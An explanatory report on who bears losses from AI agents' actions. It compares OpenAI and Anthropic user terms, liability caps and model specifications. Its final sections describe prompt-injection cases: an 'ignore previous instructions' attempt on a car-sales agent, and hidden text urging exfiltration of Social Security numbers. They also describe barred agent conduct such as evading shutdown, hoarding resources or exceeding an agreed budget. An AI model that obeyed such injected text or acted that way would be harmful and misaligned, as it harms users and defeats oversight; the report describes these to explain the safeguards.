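# Who answers for an AI agent's actions: user terms and model specifications

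## What are user terms and model specifications, and whom does each bind?

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools such as websites, accounts or a computer to take actions with limited human supervision. For example, an agent can buy a printer cartridge, not just recommend one as a chatbot can. Most current agents combine a large language model, a program that has learned to write from enormous amounts of text, with ordinary software that turns some of the model's text into actions. Companies sell agents to both the general public and businesses. ChatGPT Work, which OpenAI launched in July 2026, connects to a customer's email, calendar, shared files and office chat, and ChatGPT can choose on its own when to use these connections, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Work, an agent built to finish the job*.

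Two kinds of company document are relevant to who bears the loss when an AI agent makes a mistake, such as spending money or deleting a file when it shouldn't have. User terms are the contract that a person or business accepts to use an AI product, including any extra terms for particular features. A model specification is a published document in which a company sets out how it wants its model to behave. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, calls its specification the Model Spec, and Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, calls its a constitution. Companies also have a usage policy, which lists what customers may not do with the product and is usually part of the contract.

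### How an agent acts

The Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) describes how a model uses tools. A message at the start of the conversation lists the available tools and describes what each one does. To use a tool, the model writes a message that names the tool as its recipient. The model produces only text, so other software passes the message on and runs the tool, and the tool's response is added to the conversation as a new message. The model then reads the longer conversation and writes again, repeating the process until it marks a message as the end of its turn.

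Suppose a user asks an agent to buy four ink cartridges, email the invoice to an accountant and delete old log files from a laptop. To buy the cartridges, the model writes a series of calls that open the shop's page, put four cartridges in the basket and submit the order. Browser software performs the clicks, the shop charges the user's card, and the model receives the text of the confirmation page. To send the email, the model writes one call containing the address, message and attachment. A mail program sends it and returns a short confirmation. To delete the log files, the model writes a shell command, a line of text that the computer's operating system executes directly. The software runs the command, which deletes the files, and the computer may return nothing if it succeeds.

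In each of these steps the model sends text and receives text, but the effects on the world are quite different. The user can often cancel an order, but cannot recall an email that the accountant has already read, and may have no copy of the deleted files. OpenAI gives a sent email and a deleted file as examples of side effects that are difficult or impossible to reverse, and wants the model to take extra care with them.

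Several parties contribute to each action. The AI company trains the model. An operator, which OpenAI calls a developer, is a business or individual that builds a product on the company's model, such as a shop that runs a customer-service agent. The user gives the instruction and usually provides the accounts and the payment card. One party can fill two of these roles. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* gives the example of a developer who builds an app and is its only user, and OpenAI sometimes acts as the developer inside ChatGPT. OpenAI notes that when an operator has built the product, the model cannot detect whether there is a separate user.

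### The documents that bind the customer

Under OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), an individual enters a contract with OpenAI OpCo, LLC, a Delaware company, by using the service. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) also treat access to the service as agreement. Both companies can change their terms later. OpenAI promises at least 30 days' notice of a change that materially harms the user, and a user who disagrees must stop using the product.

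The contract that applies depends on the customer and the plan as well as the product, so two people running the same agent may have accepted different terms. OpenAI has one set of terms for individuals, a separate version for individuals in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK, and another set for businesses and developers. According to Anthropic's index of legal documents, its coding agent, Claude Code, falls under the consumer terms when a person uses it through an individual subscription and under the commercial terms when a company uses it through the API (the interface that lets other software call the model).

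Particular features have their own terms in addition to the general contract. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, contain a short section on agents that makes users responsible for what the agents do on their behalf. These terms prevail wherever they conflict with the general ones. A person who starts an agent has thus accepted several documents. OpenAI's *Using ChatGPT agent in line with our policies* (2025) lists the Usage Policies, the Service Terms and the Terms of Use for the agent the company offered at the time.

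Since the terms are a contract, either side can enforce them, though not always in court. OpenAI and its individual users agree to settle most disputes through private arbitration, and neither side may bring a class action. A user can opt out of arbitration within 30 days of opening an account, and either side can still use small claims court. Under Anthropic's consumer terms, disputes go instead to the state or federal courts in San Francisco.

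A usage policy takes effect through the same contract. Anthropic includes its policy in the consumer terms, and OpenAI requires compliance with its own. Most entries in OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) ban things like fraud, weapons development and harassment. An entry that matters for agents, in the version effective 20 November 2026, bars customers from automating high-stakes actions in sensitive areas without human review. Those actions include transactions and submissions that materially affect a person's rights, safety or access to essential services. Ordering four ink cartridges would not qualify. A customer whose agent files immigration applications without human review would probably be in breach, even though the agent did the filing.

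OpenAI can punish a breach without going to a tribunal, by cutting off access or imposing "other penalties", and the customer can appeal to OpenAI. Anthropic writes in its constitution that operators, by accepting its usage policies, also "take on responsibility" for appropriate use of Claude on their own platforms.

### The documents that shape the model

A model specification has no counterparty. OpenAI published the first Model Spec in 2024 and revises it often. Its *Model Release Notes* (2026) record an update on 18 August that dealt mainly with teenage users, false premises in questions and clarity about what the assistant can and cannot do. The Model Spec opens with an overview for human readers, and the rest consists of direct instructions to the model. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) nevertheless identifies the document's primary audience as "not the model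 but humans", meaning the employees, users, developers and policymakers who need to understand and argue about the intended behavior. Anthropic, by contrast, wrote its constitution with Claude as the primary audience and warns human readers that the text may seem odd to them for that reason.

OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution take effect through training, not through anyone's consent. OpenAI trains its models toward the Model Spec and tests how closely they follow it. It has released Model Spec Evals, a collection of test scenarios meant to cover as many of the document's statements as possible with a small number of examples. Anthropic uses the constitution in training and treats it as the final authority on how Claude should behave, but exactly how the text enters the training is less clear. In *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*,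 Shany, a law professor, complains that Anthropic gives little context on this and that its account of the more specific guidelines Claude should follow is brief and abstract.

Training does not guarantee that a model will follow its specification, and both companies admit this. OpenAI gives several reasons why its models depart from the Model Spec. Training may lag behind an updated text, since the company usually writes for behavior up to three months ahead. Training can also teach the wrong thing by accident, it can never cover every situation, and a model may give the right answers in training for reasons that don't hold in new situations. When OpenAI finds that training has taught a model to depart from the document, it treats the mismatch as a serious bug and fixes either the behavior or the Model Spec. A breach of contract gives the other side a claim, whereas here OpenAI itself decides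 which of the two to change.

The contract gives a user little basis for enforcing the Model Spec. Under OpenAI's Terms of Use, the entire agreement between the parties consists of those terms and any service-specific ones, and the Model Spec appears nowhere in them. Anthropic's consumer terms have a similar clause, which limits the agreement to the terms themselves and whatever they expressly incorporate, and they do not incorporate the constitution. The Model Spec might still be covered by OpenAI's requirement that users comply with the usage policies and "any other documentation, guidelines, or policies" that OpenAI makes available. Even then, the obligation is one the user owes to the company, so a user could not rely on it to complain that the model ignored its own specification.

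OpenAI makes some promises about its own conduct in the Model Spec. For example, it commits never to use its behind-the-scenes instructions in ChatGPT to intentionally compromise the assistant's objectivity, and it says it intends to optimize answers for the user's benefit, not for revenue. These promises concern honesty and commercial motive, so they do not help someone whose agent bought the wrong thing. A claimant might still show a judge the Model Spec as evidence of what OpenAI considered careful behavior, but the claim would have to rest on some other legal rule.

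| Document | Who writes it | Whom it addresses | How it takes effect | What can follow a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User terms | The AI company | The customer | The customer accepts by using the product | A claim by either side, before an arbitrator (OpenAI) or a San Francisco court (Anthropic) |
| Usage policy | The AI company | The customer, including operators | The user terms make it binding | Loss of access, other penalties, or a claim for breach of contract |
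| Model specification | The AI company | The model, and people who want to know how it should behave | The company trains and tests the model against it | More training, or a change to the document |

OpenAI says its usage policies complement the Model Spec. The Model Spec covers how the model should behave, and the usage policies cover how people should use it. OpenAI adds that the Model Spec describes "the model, not the entire product". The product also includes memory, monitoring and the software that carries out tool calls. For a mistaken purchase, that software can matter as much as the model, because it is where a company would set a spending limit that the model cannot override.

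### Four meanings of "responsible"

In its constitution, Anthropic calls itself "ultimately responsible for Claude," but its consumer terms make the user responsible for all of Claude's actions on the user's behalf. The two statements seem to conflict because they use "responsible" in different senses. Much of the argument over agents mixes up the word's meanings in the same way. It has at least four in this context.

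Suppose the agent from the earlier example orders forty cartridges when the user asked for four. The simplest question is who or what caused the order, a factual question with several true answers. The model wrote the wrong number, the user started the agent, and a confusing page on the shop's website may have contributed.

The AI company, the operator and the user each had some control over whether the order went through. The AI company could have trained the model to check quantities. An operator could have built in a confirmation step, where the agent asks the user to approve an action before taking it. The user could have watched the screen or kept the card out of the agent's reach.

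A duty of care exists when the law or a contract obliges someone to take reasonable precautions. Control does not automatically create one. For example, a passer-by who notices a stranger's unlocked car could wait beside it, but has no legal duty to do so.

Having to pay is also separate from being at fault. Employers often have to pay for damage their staff do on the job, even when the employer was careful and was not present. A person can also cause a loss through carelessness and owe little because a contract limits the amount.

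A user who causes an agent's actions by starting it may have to pay for them, and so may a company that controls the agent's behavior by training the model. But the obligation to pay has to come from a rule of law or a contract term. The companies' own documents also use "responsible" in different senses. The agent section of OpenAI's service terms makes users responsible for oversight, which is a duty of care, and a few lines later for transactions, which in practice means that they pay.

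An AI system can cause a loss, and whether it has control is debatable, but it cannot owe a legal duty or pay a debt. It has no legal personality, so it cannot own property, make a contract in its own name or be sued. The user, the AI company, the operator or the shop must therefore bear the cost of thirty-six surplus cartridges. Unless a rule shifts the loss, it stays with whoever suffered it first, which for a purchase on the user's card is the user.

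Loyal Agents, a project that wants providers of AI agents to accept defined duties toward their users, reviewed the consumer terms for Claude, ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok as they stood in April 2026. Its *Express disclaimer* reports that all four contracts shift risk to the user without expressly accepting any duty of loyalty. The business contracts of OpenAI and xAI also deny that the company and its customer have a legal agency relationship, in which one party acts for another and owes it loyalty, as a lawyer does for a client. The phrase "AI agent" suggests a similar relationship, but these contracts do not provide one. Loyal Agents has a stake in the reform it proposes, but anyone can check its reading against the published terms. OpenAI's newer section on agents, from November 2026, also leaves responsibility with the user.

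The user terms govern the user, and the model specification governs the model. Neither sets out a duty that the company owes to the user about how the agent must behave.

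## What do the terms make users answer for?

Section 14 of OpenAI's Service Terms makes the user responsible for what an agent does and spends, and for supervising it. Anthropic's consumer terms assign users much of the same responsibility in one sentence. Both companies also limit what they would owe for an agent's mistakes, usually to far less than an agent can spend in a few hours.

### Dots and Section 14

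Section 14 applies to "dots and related agentic features". Dots are agents that OpenAI announced at its 2026 DevDay conference. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI’s Dots are always-on agents that can investigate, build, and act* (2026), each dot runs on its own cloud computer, can connect to more than 4,000 apps and keeps working when no one has a chat window open. One of OpenAI's examples is a dot that notices an unsent invoice and prepares it for the user to approve. A dot without a task does research through read-only connections, so it cannot send or change anything. Users can write Custom Rules that set which actions a dot may take alone, which need approval and which it may never take.

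The separate computer protects the user's own machine from damage, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI launches Dots, its always-on AI agents that are always watching*. It protects the user's accounts less, because a dot with permission to send from a mailbox can send a bad email from any computer.

OpenAI begins Section 14 by stating that the user decides what access, authority and instructions a dot gets. It then makes the user responsible for "actions they take and content they share on your behalf". The order of these statements suggests that users answer for the dot because they control it. This is partly fair, since only the user chose to connect the mailbox, but OpenAI also has control over the agent. Even if a user gives clear instructions and narrow access, the dot may still place the wrong order, and Section 14 has no exception for that case. It also does not define "on your behalf",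 so it is unclear whether the phrase covers actions the user never authorized.

"Content they share" covers emails, posts and files. OpenAI's general Terms of Use already made users responsible for the product's output and required them to check it before using or sharing it. That is easy enough with a chatbot, because the user reads the answer before deciding whether to paste it into an email, but an agent can send the email before the user has seen it. The general terms also forbid users to represent the output as human-written. An agent that answers mail under its user's name without saying that a machine wrote the reply comes close to breaking that rule, and the Terms of Use don't explain how to label such a message.

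Under the second paragraph of Section 14, the user must provide oversight "appropriate to the task and its potential consequences", which includes clear instructions, suitable limits and review of the agent's actions and communications. An email to three thousand customers therefore needs much more supervision than an order for printer ink. The user has to judge the consequences in advance, although many of an agent's mistakes are hard to predict.

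OpenAI does not specify when the review should happen. If the user must review every action beforehand, an always-on agent loses most of its usefulness. A later review helps if a shop will still cancel an order, but not if someone has already read an email the agent sent. An arbitrator would have to decide what review was appropriate after the loss, when the danger looks more obvious than it did at the time. OpenAI could then argue that the user was at fault for not reviewing the action.

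The third paragraph requires users to have permission to use any card or account they provide, so a teenager who gives a dot a parent's card without asking breaches the terms before the dot buys anything. Users are responsible for transactions made on their behalf. They must also give the agent suitable guidance on purchases, monitor the accounts and promptly report any errors to the bank or payment provider.

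Section 14 gives OpenAI no role in that last step. It offers no refund procedure, doesn't promise help with a dispute, and doesn't define "errors." If a shop charges a card twice, the bank can see the problem in its own records. But if the agent from the earlier example orders forty cartridges instead of four, the shop has charged the correct price for the order it received, and the bank may see nothing wrong.

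### Paying through ChatGPT Wallet

Section 14 also points users to separate terms for ChatGPT Wallet, a payment tool that OpenAI launched the day it updated the Service Terms (Hindustan Times, *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Wallet, allowing AI agents to shop and pay*). The wallet lets a dot pay without seeing the user's card number. The user saves a card once, then sees the merchant, items, total and card before each payment and approves it with a face or fingerprint scan. The card network then issues a substitute number for the checkout. At launch, the wallet was open to a limited group of ChatGPT Pro subscribers in the United States who were 18 or over and had a US card.

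Other parties handle some of the problems that follow a purchase. Merchants remain in charge of returns and customer service, and users keep their existing card protections for eligible disputes, such as a claim over a defective item, according to The Paypers' *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Wallet for agent payments*. It is less clear that those protections help when the goods are fine but the agent bought the wrong thing.

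Khaama Press' *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet for AI-Powered Shopping* (2026), relaying a Reuters report, says OpenAI plans to let users delegate purchases in advance at a later stage, within limits on spending, product category and time. The duty in Section 14 to give "appropriate purchase guidance" would then matter much more. At present, users can still catch a careless instruction at the approval screen. With delegated purchases, the instruction and the limits would be most of what the user contributes.

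### Connected apps, previews and businesses

The Service Terms also apply to companies, because they supplement OpenAI's business agreement as well as its consumer terms. When a company holds the account, the "you" in Section 14 most naturally means the company, not the employee who typed the instruction. Digital Trends reports that dots become available to OpenAI's Enterprise, Education and Healthcare customers only after an administrator turns them on.

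Section 7, an older part of the same document, covers apps that let ChatGPT exchange information with an outside service, such as a restaurant's booking site. It makes users "solely responsible" for the actions they take using apps, which they use at their own risk. This wording treats the user as the one who acts and ChatGPT as the tool, whereas under Section 14 the dot acts and the user answers for it. A dot that books a table through a connected app could fall under both sections.

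Section 14 drops the word "solely", which leaves some room to argue that OpenAI shares responsibility for what a dot does. That argument makes little difference under the contract alone, because the limits on OpenAI's liability apply either way. Section 7 may in any case cover much of what dots do, because they work largely through connected services.

In Section 7, OpenAI also tells users, in capital letters, not to enable an app unless they know and trust the service behind it and have reviewed its terms and privacy policy. Someone who connects ten apps to a dot is therefore expected to have reviewed twenty documents. OpenAI reserves the right to review apps but accepts no obligation to do so, and it disclaims responsibility for data once an outside service has received it.

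A similar clause covers people and businesses that build a custom version of ChatGPT, which OpenAI calls a GPT. As between the builder and OpenAI, the builder is solely responsible for the GPT's configuration, the outside tools it connects to and the output based on them. This makes the builder, as operator, responsible in roughly the way Section 14 makes the user responsible. OpenAI advises people who use someone else's GPT to choose only ones they know and trust.

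OpenAI provides alpha, preview, early-access and beta features "as-is" and does not promise that the customer's content will be safe from loss or damage. This changes little for individuals, since the general terms contain the same disclaimer. It matters more for businesses, because OpenAI also withdraws any indemnity for these features, meaning any promise to cover their losses or legal costs when an outsider makes a claim.

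Under the Service Terms, OpenAI indemnifies API and ChatGPT Enterprise customers against claims that their use of the model's output infringes someone's intellectual property. If a company's agent publishes a product description copied from a competitor's catalogue, OpenAI may have to cover the resulting copyright claim. This indemnity does not apply if the agent falsely accuses a customer of fraud or deletes a client's records, and the Service Terms add no other indemnity for what an agent does.

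Even OpenAI's protection against copyright claims has exceptions that fit agents poorly. OpenAI owes nothing if the customer ignored a relevant safety feature or used the output "in combination with products or services not provided by" OpenAI. Agents are largely used to feed output into other companies' websites and tools, so a strict reading of the second exception would remove much of the protection for them, though the clause seems to have been written with published text and images in mind.

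### Anthropic's "all Actions"

Anthropic's general consumer terms cover agents by defining "Actions" as things its services do on the user's behalf, based on the user's inputs, such as "software manipulation, data processing, and system interactions". Users are responsible for all the inputs they submit and for "all Actions". The US and UK versions in force since 8 October 2025 both contain this provision.

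Anthropic states more openly than OpenAI that the agent may misbehave. Users acknowledge that Actions may not be error-free "or operate as you intended", and that they should not rely on them without independently confirming their accuracy. Together with the sentence on responsibility, this means the user explicitly accepts the risk of a malfunction. It is less clear how a user would confirm the accuracy of an action such as deleting a folder, which, unlike an answer, cannot be accurate or inaccurate.

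By submitting inputs, the user also warrants to Anthropic that they hold every right and permission needed for Claude to take the Actions, and that directing Claude to take them will not break the law or Anthropic's rules. A user who lets Claude tidy a shared work drive therefore vouches for having permission to change other people's files. If a colleague objects that the user had no such permission, the user may have to answer to Anthropic as well as to the colleague.

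Anthropic's consumer terms have no equivalent of OpenAI's paragraphs on oversight and payments. They contain no instructions to set limits, watch a bank account or take errors to a card issuer, but the user is no less responsible for the agent's actions.

The practical differences show up when the clauses are sorted by what the agent does.

| Kind of action | OpenAI | Anthropic, US consumer terms |
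|---|---|---|
| Purchase | User answers for the transaction, guides the agent, monitors accounts and takes errors to the bank or payment provider | User answers for it as for any Action. No clause on shopping, but users may not rely on Claude to buy or sell securities |
| Message | User answers for content the agent shares and must review communications | User answers for it as for any Action and may not use Actions to deceive anyone |
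| Running code | User answers for it under the general rule on actions. No specific clause on deleted files | User answers for it. "Software manipulation" is one of the listed examples of an Action |

OpenAI's terms give the most attention to purchases and the least to running code, although a shell command can do harm that a bank can't reverse as it might a payment. The section of the Service Terms on code generation is a single sentence about licences, which warns that generated code may contain material that belongs to others. Under another section, software that a customer installs on its own machines counts as part of the service and carries the same disclaimers. A company that runs OpenAI's software on its own servers is therefore no better protected under the terms than one that uses it in the cloud.

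### When the agent wording appeared

Archived versions show that Anthropic's contracts only recently began to cover agents. The US terms of 3 February 2024 described a product that received "Prompts" and returned "Outputs", and made the user responsible for the prompts. The terms for the European Economic Area of 13 May 2024 used the same two words. A later, undated UK version replaced "Prompts" with "Inputs" and mentioned integration with third-party services, but it still had no term for actions the product took.

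By 1 May 2025 Anthropic had added "Actions" to its UK terms, along with the sentence that makes users responsible for all of them. It mostly inserted the new word into existing sentences. For example, users had already agreed not to rely on outputs without confirming their accuracy, and Anthropic extended this to "Outputs or Actions", which is why the terms refer, oddly, to the accuracy of an action. By 8 October 2025 the UK terms also barred users from using Actions to gain unauthorized access to systems or to deceive people, and from relying on them to trade securities.

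OpenAI instead puts its wording on agents in its Service Terms, which it can extend product by product. Its Terms of Use of 1 January 2026 have no clause on agents. Section 14 of the Service Terms names ChatGPT Wallet, so at least that part of the text is as new as the wallet.

Anthropic's older terms, from February 2024, already made users responsible for all activity under their accounts, which arguably includes what an agent does there. But that clause follows a ban on sharing passwords and is clearly aimed at a friend or thief who logs in, so a user could have argued that it wasn't meant to cover damage done by the company's own software. The newer wording makes that argument much harder.

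Anthropic's current terms set the same limit on its liability to US consumers as the February 2024 terms did. In 2024 the product could give a bad answer, but only a person could act on it. Now the product can act on its own answers, so a single failure can cause the user a much larger loss.

### Disclaimers, caps and indemnities

Three sets of clauses limit what a user can recover. The first is the warranty disclaimer. A warranty is a legally binding promise about a product's quality, and in many places the law adds some of these promises to a sale even if the seller never made them. OpenAI provides its services "as is" and disclaims all warranties, including fitness for a particular purpose. Anthropic does the same and names Actions specifically. Under these terms, a user whose agent fails therefore can't base a claim simply on the product not working as it should.

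OpenAI's terms also exclude indirect and consequential damages, and they list lost profits and lost data among them. Lawyers distinguish direct losses, such as the price of a wrong purchase, from consequential ones, such as losing a client because the wrong goods arrived. If an agent deleted a year of a user's photographs, the exclusion of lost data would apply. It is less clear whether the exclusion covers wasted money, because the list ends with the vague phrase "or other losses".

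Anthropic's US terms exclude direct damages too. Read literally, they leave the user with no damages at all, even if Anthropic could have foreseen the harm. The same section also contains a liability cap, which limits how much the company can owe and matters only if a court refuses to apply the full exclusion. Both companies apply their limits only as far as the law permits, and some places do not permit all of them.

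OpenAI caps its total liability at the larger of $100 and what the user paid in the previous twelve months for the service that gave rise to the claim. This cap predates the November agent section, since ConductAtlas, a website that tracks changes to companies' terms, recorded it in September 2026. Anthropic's cap is the larger of $100 and six months' payments. Each cap covers the company's total liability, so it does not reset if a user's agent makes a second expensive mistake.

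Anthropic's UK terms are better for users, although they contain the same sentence on "all Actions". The company accepts responsibility for foreseeable loss caused by its breach of the terms or its negligence. It does not limit liability for death or injury caused by its negligence, and it acknowledges that paying subscribers have a right to a service of satisfactory quality. The terms still include a liability cap, set at the larger of £100 and six months' payments.

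It is unclear how the UK cap fits with the promise on foreseeable loss. The cap applies "except as otherwise set out in this Section 10", but it appears in Section 11, and Section 10 is about who owns the service. The cross-reference is probably left over from an earlier numbering. If it is meant to refer to Section 11, a user could argue that the cap does not apply to foreseeable losses. Anthropic would presumably answer that the cap would then limit almost nothing.

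Some terms require the customer to indemnify the company. OpenAI's Terms of Use require this only of businesses and organizations, which must cover OpenAI's losses and legal fees when third parties bring claims over their use of the service. Anthropic's US consumer terms require an indemnity from every user, and it expressly covers the use of Actions. Anthropic's UK terms have no indemnity clause, but the company warns that a user whose access it ends for a serious violation may be responsible for its losses.

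A US consumer's agent might, while seeking a refund from a plumber, email his other customers and call him a thief. If the plumber sued Anthropic, the indemnity clause would require the user to pay Anthropic's legal fees and any damages, with no upper limit. Anthropic's own liability to that user, on a $20 plan, is capped at $120.

### A $3,800 mistake on a $20 plan

Suppose a subscriber who has paid OpenAI $20 a month for at least a year asks an agent to book a cottage for the first week of June. The agent books the first week of July instead, and the $3,800 rental is non-refundable. TechRadar reports that dots went first to Pro and Business Premium subscribers, so a $20 subscriber's agent would have to be one of the "related agentic features" that Section 14 also covers.

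Under Section 14, the subscriber first turns to the rental company and the card issuer. The owner accepted a valid booking and may refuse to cancel it, and the card issuer sees a charge for the price shown on the website. If neither helps, the subscriber can turn to OpenAI, but must show that OpenAI did something legally wrong. The disclaimer rules out a claim that the agent should have worked, and Section 14 makes the booking the subscriber's responsibility, so the claim would need another basis, such as negligence or a consumer-protection statute.

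Suppose it finds one, and an arbitrator decides that the wasted rent is a direct loss. Twelve payments of $20 come to $240, which is more than the $100 minimum, so OpenAI owes at most $240. The subscriber bears at least the other $3,560, about 94 per cent of the loss. Under Anthropic's formula the cap is six payments, or $120, and the subscriber bears at least $3,680. Someone who joined two months ago has paid only $40, so the cap is the $100 minimum with either company.

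A more expensive plan raises the cap. ClawBeat's *Full Guide to OpenAI dots* (2026) lists Pro tiers at $100, $200 and $500 a month. It is a weak source on prices because it briefly summarizes someone else's newsletter. The table applies both companies' formulas to those prices after a year of payments, though Anthropic's plans may be priced differently.

| Monthly price | OpenAI's cap | User's share of $3,800 | Cap under Anthropic's formula | User's share of $3,800 |
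|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free | $100 | $3,700 | $100 | $3,700 |
| $20 | $240 | $3,560 | $120 | $3,680 |
| $100 | $1,200 | $2,600 | $600 | $3,200 |
| $200 | $2,400 | $1,400 | $1,200 | $2,600 |
| $500 | $6,000 | $0 | $3,000 | $800 |

Only OpenAI's most expensive tier has a cap that exceeds the loss, and even that depends on what counts as "the service that gave rise to the claim". If the service is ChatGPT, the whole subscription counts toward the cap. But the first dot comes at no extra charge, so OpenAI could argue that the user paid nothing for the service that failed, which would bring the cap back to $100. The broader reading seems more natural because the general terms list ChatGPT itself as an example of a service. Anthropic avoids this ambiguity by counting everything the user paid for its services.

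The amount users can recover also affects whether they bring a claim, and for the subscriber it is $240 at most. A user in dispute with OpenAI must first send a notice and allow 60 days for an informal settlement, with a settlement conference if either side asks for one. After that, either side can start arbitration before a retired judge or a California lawyer, normally by video. OpenAI promises not to seek its legal costs unless the arbitrator finds the claim frivolous, which removes one deterrent.

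The terms rule out class actions, which would normally make small claims like this worth pursuing. The nearest substitute is batch arbitration. If 25 or more people with the same or similar lawyers file similar claims within 90 days, the arbitration provider groups the claims into batches of up to 50, each with one arbitrator, one hearing and one set of fees. If a faulty update made hundreds of agents book the wrong week, batching would spread the cost of the case. A single subscriber can also go to small claims court, but the $240 cap applies there too.

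## How do model specifications limit what an agent does on its own?

Under the user terms, the user bears the losses from most mistakes, so the user's best protection is an agent that makes few of them. OpenAI and Anthropic both try to train such agents and publish their aims. In the Model Spec, OpenAI asks its models to agree on limits with the user before acting and then stay within them. It set out these rules in detail in the version of 27 October 2025 and revised some on 29 October 2026. Anthropic's constitution has much the same aims but leaves more to Claude's judgment.

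### Who can override what

Every rule in the Model Spec has an authority level that determines who can override it. Instructions from operators and users also have levels, and the model should follow the higher one when two conflict. OpenAI used five levels in the October 2025 version and has kept them.

| Level | Where the instructions come from | Who can override them |
|---|---|---|
| Root | The Model Spec only | Nobody |
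| System | The Model Spec, or messages that OpenAI adds to the conversation | OpenAI |
| Developer | The operator, plus some defaults in the Model Spec | OpenAI, and the operator for the defaults |
| User | The user, plus some defaults in the Model Spec | Users and operators, for the defaults, if they do so explicitly |
| Guideline | The Model Spec | Users and operators, even by implication |

The difference between the bottom two levels matters for agents. Users can override a guideline implicitly, so asking the model to talk like a pirate lifts the guideline against swearing. They can override a user-level default only with an explicit instruction, so sounding impatient is not enough.

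An operator's instructions take priority over a user's. In one of OpenAI's examples, a customer tells a car dealer's sales agent to ignore its previous instructions and sell a car for $1, and the agent should refuse. When two instructions at the same level conflict, the later one applies, so a user who sets a $50 limit and then writes "make it $80" has raised the limit. If two root rules conflict, the model should do nothing.

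OpenAI gives web pages, emails and the results of tool calls no authority, to stop prompt injection, in which an agent mistakes instructions hidden in a page, email or file for its user's wishes. In another example, a user pastes in an article on productivity and asks for an email summarizing it. The pasted text ends with an instruction to search the user's mailbox for Social Security numbers and forward them to a stranger. This case is awkward because the instruction is unquoted and inside the user's own message, which would normally carry the user's authority. OpenAI wants the model to draft the summary, point out the odd instruction and send nothing unless the user asks again.

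### Agreeing on a scope

An agent that asked permission before every click would be of little use. OpenAI adds that users who are constantly asked for approval may start approving everything by habit. It therefore requires a scope of autonomy, an understanding between user and agent about what the agent may do alone. The scope covers the sub-goals the agent may pursue, the side effects the user accepts (such as money spent or data used) and when the agent must stop and ask.

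Sometimes the product sets the scope. A programmer who turns on a coding tool's option to apply changes automatically has agreed to let the agent edit the code. For a more complicated task, the agent proposes a scope and the user corrects it, much as a consulting firm describes its planned work before starting. OpenAI wants the agent to request as little access as the task needs and to ask about the points where a mistake would do the most harm.

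OpenAI also wants the scope recorded in a short form with fixed fields, so that the platform running the agent can check and enforce it. The suggested fields are the allowed tools, a deadline, a maximum cost, constraints on particular tools, and free text for everything else. For the four ink cartridges from the earlier example, the form might allow only a browser, name one shop, and set a maximum of $150 and a deadline of six o'clock.

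If the cartridges cost $30 each, four would cost $120, which is within the $150 limit, and forty would cost $1,200. Software that compared the basket with the record would block the order for forty even if the model had misread its basket. Relying on the model to obey the limit is a weaker safeguard, because a model that has confused four with forty may also treat the order as within budget.

It is hard to tell from the Model Spec which products have such a record, because OpenAI warns that parts of the document may describe features still under development. A spending limit also doesn't prevent mistakes that cost less than the limit. A $4,000 limit, for example, would have allowed the $3,800 cottage booking for the wrong week.

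Every scope must include a shutdown timer, after which the agent stops until someone confirms a new scope. This suits a task with a natural end, such as buying ink, but it is less clear how it suits an always-on dot. A dot that watches for unsent invoices would need its user to renew the scope from time to time, or a timer so long that it hardly limits the dot.

The agent must keep to the scope even when leaving it would benefit the user. If the shop sells a pack of ten cartridges for $160, half the usual price per cartridge, the agent has to ask before exceeding its $150 limit, even by $10. Only the original user or developer can approve the change. If the agent could exceed the limit whenever it expected the user to benefit, the limit would not protect the user from the agent's misjudgments.

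An agent may not add goals of its own either. If a user describes a quarrel with a colleague, the model can suggest what to write but must never contact the colleague on its own. OpenAI also bars its models from pursuing their own survival, evading shutdown, or accumulating resources such as computing power and passwords. The ban also covers reporting a user's wrongdoing to the authorities on the model's own initiative, although OpenAI's staff may report it in serious cases.

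OpenAI requires explicit authorization for some activities even if they would help with the task. These are hacking, deception, acquiring resources, self-modification and creating sub-agents to take over part of the work. An agent that delegates must make sure that its sub-agents, and any they create, work within the same scope. An order to stop must reach all of them.

OpenAI does not specify how sub-agents share a budget. If an agent with a $150 limit creates five sub-agents and each treats the limit as its own, they could spend $750 in total. The more natural reading is that $150 covers the whole task, but that requires a running total across all the agents, which a model with access only to its own conversation can't keep without help from the surrounding software.

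### Booking a trip to London

OpenAI illustrates the scope with an example in which a user asks the agent to plan and book a business trip to London for 15 to 18 March, with flights from San Francisco, a hotel near Canary Wharf and ground transport. The user tells the agent to go ahead and book everything through a saved travel account.

Before booking, the agent should reply with its understanding of the job, which includes flights arriving on 15 March and returning on the 18th, three hotel nights, transfers, a total budget of $4,000 and completion within 24 hours. It should also say that it will assume the user prefers non-stop flights, and ask whether to start.

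The user never mentioned a budget or a deadline, so both start as the model's suggestions. Listing them lets the user change them before they become limits. It also reveals ambiguities the user may have missed. Flights from San Francisco to London usually land the next day, so arriving on the 15th means leaving on the 14th. A user who meant to leave on the 15th can correct the plan before paying. A similar message about the cottage would have shown the wrong week.

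Suppose the user agrees. The agent finds flights for $2,450, a hotel at $460 a night for three nights and transfers for $150, a total of $3,980. Before it can book, the hotel sells out, and the next suitable one costs $495 a night. The total is now $4,085, which is $85 over the agreed limit, so the agent has to ask the user or find something cheaper. If staying one more night would cut the airfare by $500, the agent must also ask before extending the trip. The user would probably say yes, but the agreed trip ends on the 18th.

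### Side effects within the scope

An agent can do damage without leaving its scope, so OpenAI had a separate rule on side effects, which was also at root level in October 2025. OpenAI tells the model to keep each action in proportion to the goal and to avoid lasting harm that the user may not have meant to allow. The agent should prefer steps it can reverse itself over steps the user would have to reverse.

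Before taking a step that can't be reversed, the agent should try to limit the damage in case its plan fails or someone stops it halfway. It might back up the files, do a trial run or keep a clear log of its actions and how to undo them. In the earlier example, a backup would have made it possible to restore the log files deleted by mistake.

Side effects can be less obvious than a purchase or a deletion. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asking about a tax credit gives the agent their income and Social Security number. The agent finds a page that tells it to visit a web address containing both figures. Opening that address would send both to whoever runs the site, so the agent should look for an official source instead. OpenAI wants the model to judge whether both the tool and the site are trustworthy, since a reliable browser can still send private data to a malicious site.

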